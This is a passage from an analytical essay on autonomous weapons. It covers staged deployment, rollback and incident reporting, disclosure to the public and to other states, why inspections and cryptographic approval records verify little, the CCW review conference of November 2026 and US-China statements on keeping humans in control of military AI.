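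That defence fails if an army attacks partly to collect data. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026. She also reports that Russia has been sending jet-powered drones by day, although they work better at night, and that analysts think the purpose is to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If the analysts are right, people in Ukrainian cities are unwilling test subjects who gain nothing from the results.

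The risk of a combat test also depends on what the army is testing. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes a Ukrainian brigade that tested AI navigation for ground robots during a combat mission. If navigation fails, the brigade will usually lose a robot. A fault in choosing targets can kill people who had no part in the fighting, so armies have much more reason to finish testing target selection outside combat.

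### Small steps, rollback and incident reports

In reply to these objections, supporters of graduated deployment mainly propose making the steps smaller, reversing them automatically when something goes wrong, and collecting reports of failures from every unit.

Smaller steps limit the harm from each mistake in judgement. In the farmland example, suppose the army first moves to the desert's edge, where only 1 per cent of cases are new. With the same 5 per cent error rate on those cases, they add 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate instead of 0.5. If the force makes 600 decisions a week and investigators need a week to confirm a wrongful attack, about three more such attacks occur during the investigation with the larger step and about 0.3 with the smaller one. But the fault also takes longer to appear with the smaller step, because the army would need about 6,000 decisions, not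 600, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Small steps therefore help most when investigation is slow, and they increase the pressure to skip ahead.

Automatic rollback helps overcome the reluctance to reverse a step, because the restriction returns without anyone having to admit a mistake or win an argument. But it cannot reach a weapon that is out of contact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for writing legal limits into machines, describes a hypothetical search-and-rescue drone that receives the cancellation of its authority only when its radio link returns. For a jammed weapon, a permission that expires by the weapon's own clock is safer than one that someone has to revoke.

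Rollback has other drawbacks. An enemy who knows the triggers might stage an incident to ground a whole fleet. Returning to last month's software may also bring back a weakness to jamming that engineers have since fixed. Restricting what the weapon may do is therefore often better than restoring an old version.

Incident reports are the best of the three responses to the problem of rare disasters. A fault that would occur once in ten years in one unit may occur several times a year among a hundred, if it affects each unit independently. The incident repository that the US Senate committee proposed could pool such reports, though near misses can go unrecorded if the machine corrects them without reporting them. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder, which broadcasts the aircraft's position. The developers had written software to detect and handle misaligned data,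 but they did not monitor how well it worked, so they did not know how often the data were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

None of these measures obtains anyone's consent or stops an enemy from learning. An army can reduce both problems by flying the new software over the next place on the ladder before letting it attack, as engineers did with the satellite. The drone would record what it would have attacked, and reviewers would compare its choices with what was there. This would expose many mistakes about harvesters and trailers without killing anyone. If the drone carried the new software in a sealed computer that wiped itself after a crash, the enemy would also learn less from the wreckage. Unarmed flights would not show how people on the ground or enemy soldiers react once the drones begin to fire, so the first armed flights would carry some risk that no earlier stage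 had measured.

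## Openness to the public and to other states

People who live where a new weapon makes its first armed flights usually have only its owner's word that it works. A farmer whose brother died in an attack wants to know whether somebody chose his brother as a target, whether the weapon mistook him for someone else, and whether it will happen again. Legislators can refuse to pay for the weapon, but the officials who tell them how well it works are often the ones who want to buy it. Allies need to know whether the weapon can recognise their vehicles, which may never have appeared in its training data.

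An adversary needs evidence most urgently when something goes wrong. On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed. Two days later India said that a technical malfunction had caused an accidental launch. Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once, and asked for a joint investigation. In August India dismissed three air force officers and blamed the launch on their failure to follow procedure, so its first explanation had been incomplete at best. The missile killed nobody and the two nuclear-armed states stayed calm. They might not have stayed calm if an armed drone had crossed the border during a crisis and begun to choose targets.

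### What owners can disclose, and to whom

| Tool | What the owner discloses | To whom | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policies and review procedures | The rules for approving and using weapons | Everyone | What the owner has promised |
| Independent evaluators | The weapon or its test data, in confidence | Evaluators, who publish a verdict | That someone outside the programme reached the same conclusion |
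| Shared test standards | Test methods, and perhaps results | Allies, sometimes rivals | That two states' figures measure the same thing |
| Notification of incidents | The time, place and suspected cause of a failure | The state affected | That the owner admits the event, but not that it was an accident |
| Inspections | Hardware, and perhaps software | Inspectors from other states or a treaty body | What the weapon was like on the day of the visit |
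| Tamper-proof records of attacks | What the operator saw and did | Investigators, after a complaint | That nobody has altered the record since |

A published policy is useful to outsiders only if they could catch the owner breaking it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) calls for "verifiable claims", which are precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. A promise to use autonomous weapons responsibly is too vague to qualify, but a single confirmed case would show that an owner had broken a promise never to let the weapons select people as targets.

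Most international commitments are fairly vague. The United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it by late November 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration calls for measures such as rigorous testing, but it is not legally binding and nobody checks whether the signatories comply.

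Independent evaluators can examine secret data that the public cannot see. Brundage and colleagues recommend a task force to work out how to conduct and pay for outside audits of AI systems. How evaluators are paid matters because an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. A legislature could hire its own evaluators and give them security clearances. An adversary would be harder to satisfy. It would expect evaluators chosen by the weapon owner's government to support that government, and the owner would be unlikely to let the adversary choose them.

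Shared test standards reveal less about the weapon itself. Suppose one state reports that its drone misidentifies 1 vehicle in 1,000 and another reports 1 in 200. The second drone may be better if its testers used farm machinery in smoke while the first state's testers used cars on an empty road. Under a common standard, both states would test with the same mix of objects and conditions. Allies could also lend each other vehicles and uniforms for the tests, to find out before a joint operation whether a partner's drone mistakes their ambulances for targets.

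### Convincing an adversary that it was an accident

A state that tells another its weapon malfunctioned is not very convincing, because it could say so just as easily after a deliberate attack. Suppose officers in the state under attack think there is a 20 per cent chance that the attack was a malfunction. The attacking weapon's owner would certainly report a real malfunction, but it would also claim one after perhaps 80 per cent of deliberate attacks. By Bayes' rule, its message should raise the officers' estimate only to 24 per cent.

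An owner can make a claim of malfunction more credible by taking a step that would hamper a real attacker, such as grounding every drone of the same type where the other side can see it. If an owner would do this after 90 per cent of malfunctions but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, that step alone raises the probability that the incident was a malfunction from 20 to 69 per cent. The weapon's records could raise it further. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a claim made over a hotline needs supporting evidence.

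A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Regular contact may work better than a line kept for emergencies. Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review dangerous encounters between their ships. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft in *AI and International Stability* (2021).

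### Why an inspection shows so little

Arms inspectors have traditionally counted things that are hard to change quickly. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on each other's missiles, and adding warheads across a whole missile force would have taken months.

Inspectors could count drones too, but they could not tell from the count which ones attack without approval, because that may depend only on a software setting. Suppose an inspector visits a depot with 1,000 drones and confirms that every one needs approval to attack. If new software takes five minutes per drone to install and the owner has 50 laptops, the owner can make all 1,000 drones autonomous within 100 minutes of her leaving and change them back before her next visit.

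Honest owners also have a problem, because they cannot prove that they are keeping their word. Brundage and colleagues explain that arms control has no outside authority to force compliance, so states mostly rely on the threat that if one breaks the rules, others will follow. If nobody can check compliance, each state may assume that the others are cheating and start building the weapon itself.

They see more promise in controlling hardware. Inspectors can in principle count and track chips and robot parts, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can reproduce it at almost no cost. States could also limit a drone's range, payload or endurance. A drone that can fly only five kilometres cannot attack vehicles a hundred kilometres behind the front, whatever its software. But such limits would apply equally to drones under full human control, which armies would be reluctant to give up.

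An inspector could also check the software. A secure chip in the drone could issue a signed statement identifying the program the drone is running, and the inspector could compare this with the version she had approved. But she would have to trust a chip that belongs to the owner, who might replace it or bypass it with a second computer. She would also have to know that the approved version contained no hidden autonomous mode, which would mean studying code the owner wants to keep secret.

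Arms control can work without verification. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 without any inspections, and the ban has largely held. Brundage and colleagues list other conditions that help arms control succeed: a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons, a weapon whose horror outweighs its military value, and few states whose agreement is needed. Blinding lasers met the first two fairly well. Autonomous drones do badly on all three because the difference between permitted and prohibited drones lies in their software, armies find them very useful, and many countries can build them.

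### Checking afterwards who approved an attack

Since inspectors cannot establish what a drone will do tomorrow, some researchers would have them check what it did yesterday. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that states keep records of what the operator saw and did in each attack, and use cryptography to show that nobody has altered them. A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

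1. When an operator approves an attack, her control station saves the picture on her screen, the target's position, the time and her approval, which she signs with an electronic key.
2. The station calculates a short code from the file, known as a hash, and sends only the hash to an outside body, which records when it arrived.
3. A state that believes an autonomous weapon has attacked it gives the outside body the time and place of the attack.
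4. The owner hands over the file for that attack, and investigators calculate the hash again.

Changing a single pixel in the file would produce a completely different hash. If the file's hash matches the one received earlier, the file existed when that hash arrived and nobody has changed it since. The hash does not reveal the picture, so the owner gives away very little about its sensors unless someone makes a complaint.

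The outside body could also check a random sample of attacks. If it picks 59 and finds a valid approval for every one, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all the attacks lacked one. But the owner might leave its autonomous attacks off the list the body samples from. Complaints help expose such omissions because the people under attack know where the explosions were, and an attack with no record would be suspicious.

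The scheme is weakest when the records are made, because a program could generate a picture and a signed approval for every attack and the hashes would still match. Investigators could look for signs of this, such as an operator who approved 300 attacks in an hour, and could ask to interview her. The timing of the hashes is also a problem. Sending each one before the attack may warn an enemy who intercepts the traffic, while sending them all the next morning gives the owner a night to forge the records.

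Even a genuine approval record shows only that a person pressed a button. Experiments on automation bias suggest that she may not have thought about the target. The drone may also have hit something else, though investigators could check by comparing the approved position with the crater. If the owner openly describes the weapon as autonomous, there may be no approval for the individual attack, and the record would have to show who released the weapon, in what area and for how long.

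### What an enemy learns from disclosure

Publishing a weapon's test results can help an enemy evade it. If testers report that a drone overlooks tanks covered with farm tarpaulins, enemy crews will cover their tanks with them. Even from a table of error rates by weather, an enemy would learn to move in fog. But if the owner publishes only that the weapon passed its tests, outsiders have to trust the owner about everything that matters to them.

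Security researchers often tell the owner about a fault first and publish it after the repair. In 2016 the Pentagon invited outsiders to attack some of its public websites, and they found 138 valid weaknesses for it to fix. It is harder to let outsiders attack a weapon. Waiting for a repair before publishing also works less well for a target recogniser, because engineers may not know how to remove the weakness, and retraining may create another.

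Owners could publish how many of a weapon's attacks hit the wrong target without disclosing the causes. A figure such as 3 of the last 2,000 attacks would be of little use to an enemy but would tell the public a great deal. However, the public would have to rely on the owner's own count. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five of the strikes by the American-led coalition had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. People had directed those strikes, and the coalition had every opportunity to investigate them. An owner's figures for autonomous attacks far behind enemy lines would probably be even less complete.

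The best evidence for the public may come from people whom the weapon's owner does not control, such as journalists, hospital staff and investigators who can reach the site. They can establish whom an attack killed, but they usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose the target unless the owner opens its records.

### Whom the weapons are for

*Trusting technology to wage war* objects to the way officials talk about trust. It finds that British, American and Australian military documents often take trustworthy weapons for granted. The Royal Australian Navy, for example, writes that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities". A British strategy says the immediate challenge is to ensure that ethical issues and questions of trust "do not impede" responsible development. American documents contrast the United States' concern for ethics with its adversaries' willingness to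 tolerate less trustworthy machines.

The paper argues that this language presents trust as an engineering problem and so sidelines the political question of whom the armed forces will attack and why. It builds on the work of international relations scholar Maja Zehfuss, who argues that talk of ethical warfare has helped to legitimise war instead of restraining it.

The evidence for this is limited. The paper concentrates on documents that use the language of trust prominently, so it may miss careful thinking about the weapons' use that the same officers put in other documents. It also acknowledges that it has not shown how the language affects military decisions or how audiences receive it.

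Defenders of work on trustworthiness can also reply that reliability matters under any policy. A country that fights only in self-defence still needs weapons that can tell an ambulance from a tank. Civilians in a country attacked unjustly also need the attacker's weapons to make that distinction, perhaps even more.

This is a good reply when the weapon's mistakes cause the harm, but it does not help when the orders do. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in 2024, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had at times permitted attacks expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant identified by Lavender, an AI system. The army disputed the account. If it is accurate, better software would not have saved those civilians, because the policy accepted their deaths. A drone that carries out such a policy as ordered could pass every reliability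 test and still be more dangerous to civilians than one that breaks down.

Outsiders therefore need to know about the orders for using an autonomous weapon as well as the weapon itself. A government could publish which kinds of target its autonomous weapons may attack and whether they may operate in towns. It could give a parliamentary committee the more sensitive rules, such as how many civilian deaths a commander may accept. It could do both without revealing how the sensors work.

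### The review conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference that many hoped would start negotiations on a binding treaty.

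The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) published a working paper in August on what a binding instrument should contain. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people, with limits on the rest. The first ban would make a lack of warranted trust a legal reason not to use a weapon.

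*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed and highly critical account of the week of the conference. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gives a count of supporters at the conference's mid-point. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed alternatives to every operative part of the text, including "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".

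At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, supporters offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", wording that no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal force remain open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

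The American government has a substantive case against a ban. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That may prove true of some weapons, but other states cannot tell which ones without seeing evidence.

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did so after CCW talks disappointed them, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard and put pressure on states that stayed out, but it would not give anyone access to their weapons.

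### What the United States says China agreed to

While diplomats argued in Geneva, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in several ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions", AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major operation should begin "without a human being involved".

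The first of these versions might require a person to approve each attack. Under the last, a general could order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose every target, because a human had launched the operation.

The agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). A written text might have settled which version the presidents meant. China gave a more general account, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

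China may also define human control differently. Breaking Defense reports that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off once it has started. By that definition, a drone with an off switch would not be autonomous even if it chose all its own targets.

The two countries have published firmer commitments before. After Joe Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House stated that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Outsiders cannot verify that commitment either, but it covers one specific decision, and each government can cite it to the other.

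Practical measures against accidents may be easier to agree on. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argued in May that the United States and China could take such measures without unrealistically limiting military innovation. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Neither measure would reveal how a weapon chooses its targets, but each side could test the channel in an exercise before a real incident, such as a stray drone, occurs.
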